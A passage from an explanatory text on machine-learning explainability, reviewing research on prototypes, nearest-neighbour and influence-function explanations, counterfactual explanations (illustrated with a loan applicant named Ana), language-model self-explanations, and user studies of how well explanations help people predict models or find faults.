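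People can also delete bad prototypes by hand. This works for something like the coloured patches, but Elhadri and colleagues warn that it can lower accuracy when the model's useful features don't match human intuition. Across the 53 papers they reviewed, they found no agreed way to judge these explanations and few tests with domain experts. They also report that training the same model twice can produce different prototypes, so before presenting a prototype as a feature the model relies on, it helps to retrain the model and check that the prototype reappears.

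### Nearest neighbours in the model's internal space

A simpler method, which works with almost any trained network, is to run the input through the network, record the values in a late layer, and find the training cases whose values are closest. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed people the three nearest training images from the class that the model had predicted. Restricting the search to that class is useful when the model is wrong. If the model calls a bee-eater a lorikeet, the user sees three lorikeets and may notice that the input lacks their blue and orange pattern.

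In the study, 320 lay participants saw images with the model's label and confidence, and decided whether each label was right. The model had labelled a third of the images correctly and mislabelled another third, and the remaining third contained faint noise designed to make it mislabel them. There were two sets of images, one from ImageNet, a large collection of mostly familiar objects and animals, and one of dog breeds.

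| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet, % correct | Dog breeds, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, nearest neighbours helped people significantly more than GradCAM did. On the dog images, people did significantly worse with neighbours than with no explanation. When the model was wrong, it had often confused breeds that a layperson can't tell apart, so the neighbours looked like good evidence for a wrong label.

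The dog result changes if one leaves out the doctored images and weights the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. People shown neighbours were then 82.9% accurate, ahead of every other group and of the model alone with a confidence cut-off (81.1%). A plausible reason is that similar-looking examples encourage people to accept the label, which helps when the model is usually right but hurts when two thirds of its labels are wrong. In a follow-up with only 11 machine-learning researchers, accuracy was also higher with neighbours (76.7%) than with GradCAM (68.0%).

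Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, dealt with two weaknesses of this set-up. The earlier model had not used the neighbours to make its prediction, so they replaced it with classifiers that predict by a vote among the 20 nearest training images. They also built versions that compare images patch by patch and draw boxes around the five pairs of patches that counted most. Whole-image comparison had labelled an ibex a parachute because the ibex and parachute pictures both had clouds in a blue sky, but patch-by-patch comparison matched the animal and labelled it correctly.

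On bird species, participants who saw plain neighbours rejected only 33.2% of the model's wrong labels. Those who saw no explanation rejected 41.2% of an ordinary network's wrong labels, and those who saw the better of the two patch methods rejected 53.5%. Overall accuracy was 64.8% with plain neighbours, 65.5% with no explanation and 69.7% with the patch method. Accuracy fell to 65.7% when the researchers showed the patch method's neighbours without the boxes marking which parts matched, so the benefit came largely from those markings.

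People who saw the boxes also rejected more of the correct labels. On ImageNet the boxes made no significant difference, and people without explanations did best, with 81.6% against 75.8% for plain neighbours. Each group there judged a different classifier on different images, so that comparison is weaker than the one with the boxes hidden. The persuasive effect extends beyond birds. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that examples, like rules, often make people rely more on AI predictions, including wrong ones.

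### Influence functions

A neighbour shows what resembles the input, whereas an influence function estimates what the training data did to the output. The direct way to find out is to remove one training case, train the model again and compare, but repeating that for every case is usually far too expensive. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, popularised a shortcut from statistics for machine learning. For a model f fitted to n training cases, the change in its output for x from removing case z is approximately

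(1/n) × ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

One computes it from right to left:

1. ∇L(z) is the direction in which the model's parameters would move to fit z worse. Removing z frees them to move that way.
2. H is the curvature of the average training loss. Multiplying by its inverse allows for the other training cases, which resist some movements more than others.
3. ∇f(x) converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the output for x.

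The lender's formula has no training data, so this example uses a simpler model that predicts the loss on a loan as the average of ten past losses. Nine borrowers cost the lender 1 each and the tenth cost 11, so the prediction is 2. Without the tenth borrower, it would be 1. The gradient for that borrower is 2 − 11 = −9 and the curvature is 1, so the estimated change from removing the case is −9/10 = −0.9. This gives an estimated new prediction of 1.1, close to the exact value of 1.

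If the 11 is a typing error for 1, the method has also found a bad record. Finding such errors is one of the most practical uses of influential cases. Koh and Liang reversed 10% of the labels in a spam dataset and found that checking the most influential emails first uncovered the wrong labels faster than checking emails at random.

The approximation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that removing one case changes the parameters only a little. Large neural networks often violate both assumptions. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. A high influence score, like a neighbour, also doesn't show what the model learned from the training case.

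### Tracing language models to their training data

For a language model, H has billions of rows and columns, so nobody can invert it exactly. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation to reach models of up to 52 billion parameters. They found that influence fell to almost nothing when a training text had the key phrases in the opposite order from the prompt. A search for similar words would not have revealed this about how the models learn.

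Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched a full training corpus of more than 160 billion tokens for the passages that most influenced an 8-billion-parameter model. Their method was the best they tested at finding passages that affected the model's predictions, but a standard keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact in question. Keyword search is therefore the better choice for a user who wants a source to check, while a developer who wants to know what shaped an answer needs the influence scores. As models grew, the most influential passages were more likely to state the fact. The method needs a gradient for every passage in the corpus, which takes roughly as much computation as a pass of training over it.

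OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, needs much less computation. It searches trillions of tokens of training data in a few seconds for passages that match parts of a model's answer word for word. A match proves that the text was in the training data, but not that it caused the answer, and the search misses paraphrased sources. OLMoTrace also requires access to the whole training corpus, which few developers publish.

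Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, aimed for accuracy instead. They note that for large models, earlier estimates of the effect of removing training data often correlate only weakly with what happens when the data is removed and the model retrained. Their method differentiates through the entire training run and predicts the result of retraining almost perfectly in their tests. Because it has to go back through the run for each output it explains, it is better suited to a few important questions about a model that is practical to retrain than to explaining every answer.

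## Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation changes the input while keeping the model and its training data fixed. For Ana, a debt of 10 instead of 15 would have led to a referral, but many other changes would have too, so most of the effort goes into choosing among them.

### The nearest input with the wanted output

Training a model means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the data. Wachter and colleagues turn this around, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the input until the output fits a target. For an input x, a model f and a wanted output y′, they look for the x′ that minimises

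λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and d penalises moving away from x. If λ is small, staying close to x lowers the loss more than reaching the target does, so the search raises λ step by step until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The search can get stuck in a poor solution, so the method repeats it from several random starting points.

The result depends heavily on how d measures distance. Adding up raw changes would make one late payment count the same as 1,000 of income. Wachter and colleagues therefore divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance between people's values and the feature's median:

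d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

A given change then counts for less in a feature that varies widely between people. Among the four applicants, the MAD is 1 for income, 2.5 for debt and 0.5 for late payments. The table shows three ways Ana could have got a referral.

| Change | New score | Raw distance | Distance with MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt from 15 to 10 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Late payments from 3 to 1 | 15 | 2 | 4 |
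| Income from 40 to 45 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Ana's nearest counterfactual is a better payment record when measured by raw distance, but a smaller debt when distances are scaled by the MAD. Wachter and colleagues suggest the MAD only as a sensible first choice, to be adapted to each task. It measures how much people differ, which is little guide to how hard it would be for Ana to repay 5,000. In a pilot study, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that the usual measures often don't match what users prefer.

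### Two foils for Ana

The search also needs a target, which should be the outcome Ana has in mind. Her options differ greatly depending on whether that target is a referral or an approval.

| Ana with | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A debt of 10 | 10 | Referred |
| No debt | 20 | Referred |
| No late payments | 25 | Referred |
| A debt of 10 and no late payments | 30 | Approved |
| An income of 50 and no debt | 30 | Approved |
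| An income of 65 | 30 | Approved |

Ana can get a referral by reducing her debt to 10. But if she wants an approval, following that advice would cost her 5,000 and get her only a human reviewer. Someone who would be happy with a referral might just as easily give up after hearing that she needs an income of 65.

With the MAD, the nearest approval is a debt of 10 with no late payments, at a distance of 8. An income of 50 with no debt is at a distance of 16, and an income of 65 is at 25. But Ana can't go back and pay on time, so the nearest counterfactual correctly explains why she wasn't approved but is useless as advice. Unless the lender stops counting old late payments, her income has to exceed her debt by at least 50.

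### What distance alone gets wrong

Researchers have added further requirements to the search, mostly in response to bad results. One is that an explanation should change only a few features. A squared distance favours many small changes over one large one. If Ana's late payments are held constant, lowering her debt by 5 gives a squared distance of 25, while lowering it by 2.5 and raising her income by 2.5 gives 12.5. With fifty features, the advice could be to change all fifty slightly. Wachter and colleagues add up absolute changes partly because this tends to leave most features unchanged. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) discard any explanation of smart-home devices that needs more than three changes.

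The search can also propose impossible values. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but with a squared distance the search proposed values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, it proposed grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Scaling the distance by the MAD kept the grades realistic, and one can also limit each feature to its range in the training data. Neither step rules out combinations that no real person has, such as a ten-year-old with a PhD. Avoiding them requires keeping the search near real cases, which can mean a larger change.

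Even a realistic counterfactual may be no use to a particular person. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced a method called DiCE that returns several different ones at once. It minimises

average miss + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × diversity

Diversity is the determinant of a matrix of similarities between counterfactuals, where two counterfactuals a distance D apart have a similarity of 1/(1 + D). For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if they are a distance of 1 apart. Ana might therefore see both the smaller debt and the higher income.

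DiCE also uses a different measure of how far a prediction falls short of the desired class. It stops penalising an input once the predicted probability is safely past the decision threshold, because pushing the probability all the way to 1 would take a larger change. To test how much DiCE's counterfactuals reveal about the model, Mothilal and colleagues gave only the counterfactuals to a simple nearest-neighbour classifier. The classifier approximated the original model near the input about as accurately as LIME did.

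People can't act on a counterfactual that requires them to be younger, so DiCE lets users choose which features the search may change and set limits on them. Trapp and colleagues filter out changes that the user can't control, but one of their examples shows that this isn't always enough. Alice wants her living room dark but finds the lamp on. She can't change the weather or the time of day, so the explanation is that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty, which doesn't help if she wants to be in the room.

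Locking features that people can't change can also hide evidence of discrimination. Race was not locked in the law school experiment, and the counterfactuals for Black students included a change of race, which showed that the predictions depended on it.

Changing one feature can also change another. Mothilal and colleagues warn that a search that ignores this could produce a counterfactual in which someone gets a higher degree while becoming younger. Similarly, if Ana borrows 5 to pay for a course that raises her income by 5, her score doesn't change. DiCE can filter out counterfactuals that break known causal rules. Wachter and colleagues defend treating features as independent because accurate causal models are hard to build and because people can use counterfactuals to look for errors in their records. Their defence works for errors, since correcting a mistyped debt doesn't affect income,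 but not for advice.

The model may also change before the person can act. Mothilal and colleagues assume that it won't. Standard methods for finding recourse (steps that would change a decision) are also meant for fixed models, according to *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026). The nearest counterfactual is especially fragile because it only just crosses the boundary. If the lender raises its referral threshold from 10 to 12 while Ana is paying off her debt, her score of 10 will be too low and it will decline her again. Reducing her debt to 5 would have given her a margin, but she would have had to pay off twice as much. The method in *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (2023) is designed to find counterfactuals that are both robust and plausible.

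### Ranges instead of points

A single counterfactual may also fail if the person doesn't follow it exactly. If Ana gets her debt down to 10.5, she scores 9.5 and the lender declines her. In *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) search for a region in which every input gets the wanted output. They prove that their method converges for decision trees, ensembles of trees and neural networks.

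One such region for Ana is an income of 40 to 45 with a debt of 0 to 10. The worst combination in it, an income of 40 and a debt of 10, scores exactly 10, so every other combination gets a referral too. Ana can also see from the region that repaying more than 5 is safe, which she couldn't learn from a single point. But the region leaves out some valid answers, such as an income of 42 with a debt of 12, and it may no longer hold if the lender changes the model. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports a house-price trial in which ranges significantly improved people's estimates compared with no explanation, while single points did not.

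### Who picks the counterfactual

Income and debt can take any value, so Ana has infinitely many counterfactuals. Whoever sets the distance measure, the locked features and the number of answers decides which ones she sees. Methods also differ in which features they change. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) counted how often each feature changed in the counterfactuals from DiCE and from the method of Wachter and colleagues. On German credit data with 20 features, the DiCE and Wachter counts agreed less with each other than the Wachter counts did with the scores from LIME and SHAP.

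This freedom makes it possible to steer people with true statements. A lender that wanted fewer repeat applications could tell Ana that she needed an income of 65 to be approved, without mentioning that an income of 50 and no debt would also be enough.

It could hide discrimination in the same way. Suppose the lender secretly gave 5 extra points to applicants of one race, and Ana was of another. With those 5 points she would have got a referral, but the lender could still truthfully tell her that a debt of 10 would have been enough. Wachter and colleagues argue that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged isn't evidence that race was irrelevant. Running the model on the changed input confirms that a counterfactual is true but doesn't reveal the ones the lender left out. An auditor with access to the model can search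 for those, though Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistics are a better way to find systematic bias than explanations of single decisions.

### Necessary and sufficient features

Counterfactuals can also test importance scores. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues call a feature's value necessary for an output to the extent that changing that feature alone would change the output, and sufficient to the extent that the output would stay the same however the other features changed. A counterfactual shows that the values it changes were necessary, while anchors are meant to identify sufficient values.

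An importance chart with Dina as the baseline ranks Ana's late payments above her income. But with approval as the foil, late payments are not necessary for her result, because she would still not be approved with a clean record alone. Her income is necessary, because raising it enough would get her approved. No feature is sufficient, because Ana could be approved with any one of the three unchanged. These findings are consistent with the chart, which measures the effect of changing Ana's values to Dina's, because the necessity and sufficiency test allows any value.

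To measure necessity, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues let the search change only one feature and counted how often it found a counterfactual. To measure sufficiency, they held that feature fixed and measured how much less often the search succeeded than when it could change every feature. They tested 200 cases from each of three income and credit datasets.

In the German credit data, each of the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest had a necessity of at most 50%, and often below 30%. The remaining features together reached almost 100%. This comparison favours the remaining features, because 17 features can be changed in far more ways than one. But even changing all three top features together did not produce counterfactuals for every applicant. Holding a top feature fixed hardly hindered the search for counterfactuals, so its sufficiency was close to zero.

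The rankings were still informative, since higher-ranked features were generally more necessary. Low sufficiency may also reflect the model rather than a fault in the scores, if the model can reach each output in many ways. In data from the lending company LendingClub, the dominant feature was the grade that the company assigns to each loan. Even this grade had a sufficiency below 20% when the search used DiCE.

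The choice of method matters more when there are many features. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues also explained a model that uses over 200 features to predict whether a patient will be admitted to hospital. DiCE ranked triage information as most important, LIME ranked the patient's main complaint highest, and SHAP ranked demographics highest. Hospitals that each relied on a different one of these methods would get very different pictures of the same model.

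### Counterfactual or causal?

A common argument for counterfactuals is that people find them natural. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) compared counterfactual and causal explanations in a study with 127 people. Participants predicted whether an app would judge someone to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five features: units drunk, body weight, drinking time, gender and whether the stomach was full.

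After each of 40 answers, participants saw the app's verdict. One group also read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another group read a cause, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without help.

Over both phases, accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causes and 59.0% in the control group. Only the difference between counterfactuals and the control group was significant, at about two more correct answers out of 40. People were clearly more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causes and trusted the app more, but counterfactuals did not differ significantly from the plain description on either measure. The comparison with causes is also partly a comparison of more information with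 less, because a causal sentence such as "Because he drank 4 units" doesn't indicate how many units would have been acceptable.

The type of feature had a larger effect. Participants did better on gender and a full stomach, each of which has two values, than on weight or drinking time. They improved on these two features between the phases but not on the others. This happened in all three groups, so the explanations didn't cause it. Warren and colleagues suggest that the number of possible values may matter more than the type of feature. They also suggest that people may understand advice to move a credit score from "bad" to "good" better than advice to move it from 3.4 to 4.6.

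Preferences also depend on the situation. Trapp and colleagues showed 17 people six scenes in which a smart home or office did something confusing. For each scene, participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual and no explanation. They did not consistently prefer either form of explanation. They tended to prefer causal explanations when they were short of time, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change the situation and the explanation included something they could do. They found causal explanations much easier to read (4.24 against 2.94 on average) but rated the content of counterfactuals slightly higher (3.65 against 3.53).

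The participants were a small group of personal contacts. The scenes also differed in several ways at once, so the results can't show which difference mattered. In some pairs, both explanations gave the same information. For example, one said that a door was locked because it was before 8:30, and the other said that the door would have been open if it had not been before 8:30. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes the results of user tests on counterfactuals as mixed and sometimes inconclusive. The evidence so far supports offering counterfactuals to people who want a different outcome, but not the claim that everyone understands them better.

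### Counterfactuals for text

Words, unlike income, have no natural numeric scale, so you can't search for a counterfactual text by adjusting numbers slightly. A common solution is to have a language model edit the text and then check whether the classifier changes its label. The first edit often fails, so in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) send failed edits back to the language model with feedback, such as the classifier's confidence, the words with the highest attributions or a written critique. They stop at the first edit that changes the label, because further edits can change it back.

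With the language model Qwen3-32B as the editor, a one-step method changed the classifier's label for 68% of film reviews and 16% of news articles. Repeating the edits with written critiques raised these figures to 98% and 73%. But for the news articles, average similarity to the original fell from 0.86 to 0.54, where 1 means identical meaning. Many of the additional label changes therefore probably came from larger rewrites, which make it harder to tell which words mattered.

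### When a language model explains itself

A language model can also propose a counterfactual for its own answer. Researchers can test it by giving the changed input to the same model in a new conversation. In one example from *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), a model rewrote a maths problem so that the answer would be 25, but got 26 when it solved the new version. The test uses a new conversation because leaving the original answer in view had a large effect on the second answer.

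Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether such counterfactuals are close to the original as well as valid. They gave seven language models short descriptions of people or houses and asked for a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a house would cost over $1.5 million. Each dataset contained every combination of values for two to four features, under 2,000 in all, so the researchers could query a model on every one and find the true nearest counterfactual.

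When asked simply for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave one that changed their prediction, but it changed the input much more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 changed its prediction every time, but on the house data it overshot the nearest counterfactual by an average of 42% of the whole range. When asked to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset, with every feature at its maximum, 46% of the time. Similarly, telling Ana that she would have got a referral with an income of a million wouldn't show her how much more income she needed.

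When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the exact nearest counterfactual more than 32% of the time on any dataset. Unstable predictions were not the main cause, at least for Llama 3.3 70B, the only model Mayne and colleagues checked. When they reworded the prediction task in 50 ways, 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording.

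Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results for large models in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They tested ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model's counterfactuals changed its own answer 4% of the time, and the largest model's did so 89% of the time. Across all the tests, each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points.

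These results are compatible with those of Mayne and colleagues, who also found high success rates when they didn't ask for the smallest change. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text remained, which doesn't show how close an edit is to the point where the answer changes. Film reviews are also an easy test. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" would change almost any competent classifier's answer, so a model can succeed by using general information about reviews, without any information specific to itself.

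Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to list the decisive words before editing. The edits then overlapped more with the words people had marked as evidence, but they didn't change the models' answers more reliably. An explanation can therefore look more reasonable without being more faithful. The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Self-explanations can be useful despite such flaws. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that they improved people's predictions of how a model would respond to altered inputs. But testing a suggested change is safer than relying on the model's account of it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that runs such tests automatically. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function that returns random numbers from 2 to 11,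 and it gave the range as 2 to 9. When the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 out of 30 responses to 1 out of 30. A language model's responses can vary between runs, so a counterfactual often describes a change in how frequently something happens, which a single run can't confirm. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost about one or two dollars.

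Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Training improved the predictions, even for prompts from a source not used in training. But when they trained a different model on the same data, it predicted the first model's behaviour just as well. They therefore found no sign that a model has special access to the reasons for its behaviour.

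## Choosing for developers and auditors who must predict a model or find its faults

Developers and auditors use explanations for particular jobs, and an explanation that helps with one job can be useless for another. With the loan model, four common jobs look like this:

- Predicting the output for a new case. What will the lender do with someone who earns 45, owes 8 and has one late payment? (Refer them, with a score of 27.)
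- Predicting the effect of a change. Would one fewer late payment raise Ana's score?
- Finding a fault in the data. If someone had filled in missing incomes with the average of 42, would the model's behaviour give it away?
- Finding reliance on an irrelevant cue. Does the score depend on which branch scanned the application?

The importance scores that compare Ana with Dina answer none of these questions. A rule that covers many applicants suits the first question, and the slope near Ana suits the second. Answering the third requires a pattern across many applicants, and answering the fourth requires somebody to think of branches.

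### Predicting outputs

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's outputs on new or altered inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured it with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students made over 2,100 predictions of how classifiers would label film reviews (positive or negative) and tabular census records (income above or below $50,000).

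The study compared five kinds of explanation: LIME's weights, anchors, a similar prototype, a series of edits that changes the output, and a composite of all four. In one test, students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and made the predictions again. In the other test, students saw a case with its output and predicted the output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original case and then with one.

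Four controls made the results more informative than those of earlier studies. Students never saw an explanation of the case they had to predict, because LIME's display includes the predicted probability, which would give the answer away. Every student first made baseline predictions without explanations. The model was wrong on half of the cases, so students couldn't succeed by guessing the true answer. They also had to answer every question, so a method that applies to only a few cases gained no advantage.

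The table shows how many percentage points students' accuracy changed after they saw explanations. The first two columns of numbers and the last two group the same responses differently.

| Explanation | Tables | Text | New cases | Altered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Series of edits | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
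| All four | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 results, LIME on tables (p = 0.014) and prototypes on altered cases (p = 0.032), are statistically significant, and we would expect one by chance. The margins of error are wide, at about 8 to 13 points either way, so the other methods may have moderate benefits that the study was too small to detect. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them beside the case in question, since students in the first test had to remember what they had learned.

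Individual questions show why some explanations failed. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor's only condition for this was the word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced that word with "teary", so the anchor no longer applied and didn't help students.

Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for the output. LIME and the composite got the highest ratings, but ratings did not predict who would answer correctly. On film reviews, one extra rating point was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. There may be a small link, but a team has little reason to expect that choosing the explanation its users rate highest will help them predict the model better.

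### When the best method reverses

Studies like this are expensive, so most compare only a few methods. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, use a trained program as a stand-in for the user, to screen methods before recruiting people:

1. Collect what a participant would see for each question, such as a case and its SHAP scores, and pair it with the right answer.
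2. Train a program on some of these pairs.
3. Measure its accuracy on pairs that it has not seen.

They repeat this for every candidate method and once without explanations. The program learns how to use the explanations, so nobody has to specify a strategy. If it does no better with an explanation than without one, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information.

To check whether people's results matched the programs', Chen and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for two tasks, with 20 people for each kind of explanation. Everyone practised on 15 questions, with feedback after every five, and then answered 15 more without feedback. The first task asked whether raising a feature would raise the model's output. The second asked whether the training data contained a missing-value fault. Both were yes-or-no questions, so guessing would get about 50% right. GAM stands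 for generalized additive model, a readable model that adds up one curve per feature.

| Explanation | Effect of raising a feature, % correct | Missing-value fault, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 69.4 ± 12.4 | 48.0 ± 5.4 |
| SHAP | 41.4 ± 6.1 | 67.4 ± 11.5 |
| GAM | 45.7 ± 7.2 | 64.4 ± 7.2 |
| None | 48.6 ± 5.6 | 40.7 ± 5.2 |

LIME was significantly better than everything else in the first task. In the second, SHAP and GAM were significantly better than both LIME and no explanation. The other differences were not significant, so the 41% for SHAP doesn't show that SHAP made people worse at the task. The methods ranked in much the same order when programs did the tasks. With the most training examples in the first task, the programs' accuracy was 99.7% with LIME and 60% to 65% with the rest.

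The reversal makes sense given what each method measures. Each question in the first task used a different small model with two features, a and b. One possible model is

output = 30 + (a − 12.5)² − (b − 12.5)²

and the question is whether raising b would raise the output. It would if b is 11.5, but not if b is 13.5, because the output peaks at 12.5. With a narrow neighbourhood, LIME's weight for b is about +2 in the first case and −2 in the second, so its sign gives the answer. If b varies evenly between 7.5 and 17.5, its SHAP score, which is relative to the average, is about +7.3 in both cases, although the right answers are opposite.

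For the second task, the researchers created the fault by replacing the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38. A model trained on that data learns that people aged exactly 38 tend to earn more. Participants saw plots of the scores for 1,000 people at a time, and a plot of SHAP scores against age has a spike at 38. LIME probably did badly because a line fitted across a spike, which rises on one side and falls on the other, can be almost flat. GAM scores, which are also contributions, followed the same pattern as SHAP in both tasks.

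The programs also detected the fault more often when given SHAP scores for more people at once: 63% of the time with one person, 84% with ten and 99.8% with a hundred. An auditor looking for faults in the data should therefore plot many explanations together instead of reading them one by one.

A program's score still does not predict how well people will do. People were right 69% of the time where the program was right more than 99% of the time, partly because some participants never worked out how to use LIME's weights. Chen and colleagues also ran programs on a version of Hase and Bansal's task and got the same ranking, with LIME first, anchors second and no explanation last. But their programs were given an explanation of the case they had to predict, which Hase and Bansal had not allowed for people. The programs' near-perfect scores with LIME may therefore come partly from explanations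 that revealed the answer.

Chen and colleagues left counterfactual explanations out of the first task because the nearest changed input may alter a feature other than the one in question. The simplest remedy is to query the model directly, as it is for the limits that the impossibility theorems prove for attributions. A single run of the model would not reveal a data fault, however.

### Data scientists and a suspicious spike

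The participants in the second task knew they were looking for a fault, unlike those in the study that the fault came from, *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020). In that study, the researchers gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset, a model and either SHAP or GAM charts, and asked them questions related to six planted problems. They counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as finding the problem.

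On average, participants found 2.5 of the six. Four of the 11 noticed something wrong with age 38, and only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category. One participant saw the spike but accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average, and several trusted the tools because they were public and widely used.

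Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Some saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it no less ready for deployment than the others did. Across all groups, about two thirds rated it ready.

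The survey participants could not explore the data themselves, so they may have been less critical than they would be at work. The results still suggest that showing a team explanation charts and asking for general impressions is a poor way to find faults. A team could instead list the faults it is worried about before opening the charts, and require an explanation for every spike in them.

### Cues that nobody suspects

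A list of suspected faults doesn't help auditors find a misleading cue that nobody has thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal such cues. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

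The researchers tested heatmaps, influential training images and concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept. When an image contained the tag, the heatmaps highlighted it for both faulty and sound models. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For images of dogs with the tag, the four heatmap methods averaged 0.71 to 0.88 on faulty models and 0.73 to 0.81 on sound ones. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it.

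Concept scores gave fewer false alarms. They detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for those cues, but they did not detect the blur. They also cover only concepts that somebody has thought of. The researchers could not distinguish the faulty models from the sound ones using only scores for ordinary concepts.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Half the groups received a warning about possible irrelevant cues. Without a warning, the median rating for faulty models was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with no explanation. With a warning, the median fell to 2 for concept scores but stayed at 3 for heatmaps and training images.

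The researchers conclude that no method worked for people without a warning. This slightly understates how well heatmaps and concept scores did, since unwarned participants gave sound models a median rating of 4 and faulty ones a 3. But a 3 is neutral, and a neutral rating is unlikely to stop a release. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all, using a measure meant to be comparable across all types of explanation. Even if faulty and sound models get measurably different explanations, an auditor usually has just one model and doesn't know which kind it is.

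Someone who suspects that a model relies on a cue can test this more directly than by using any of these explanations, by adding the cue to other inputs and counting how often the output changes. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to build their experiment. Explanations are then mainly useful for suggesting what to test. They sometimes do this well, as with the skin-lesion classifier's coloured patches, but explanations that show no such fault are not evidence that the model has none.

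### Written reasons as a rival form

Language models can also give their reasons in ordinary sentences. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared these written reasons with feature importances. They gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters 1,204 pairs of questions, some unanswerable, about Wikipedia passages. A predictor saw a model's answer to the first question in a pair and tried to predict its answer to the second, initially without an explanation of the first answer and then with one.

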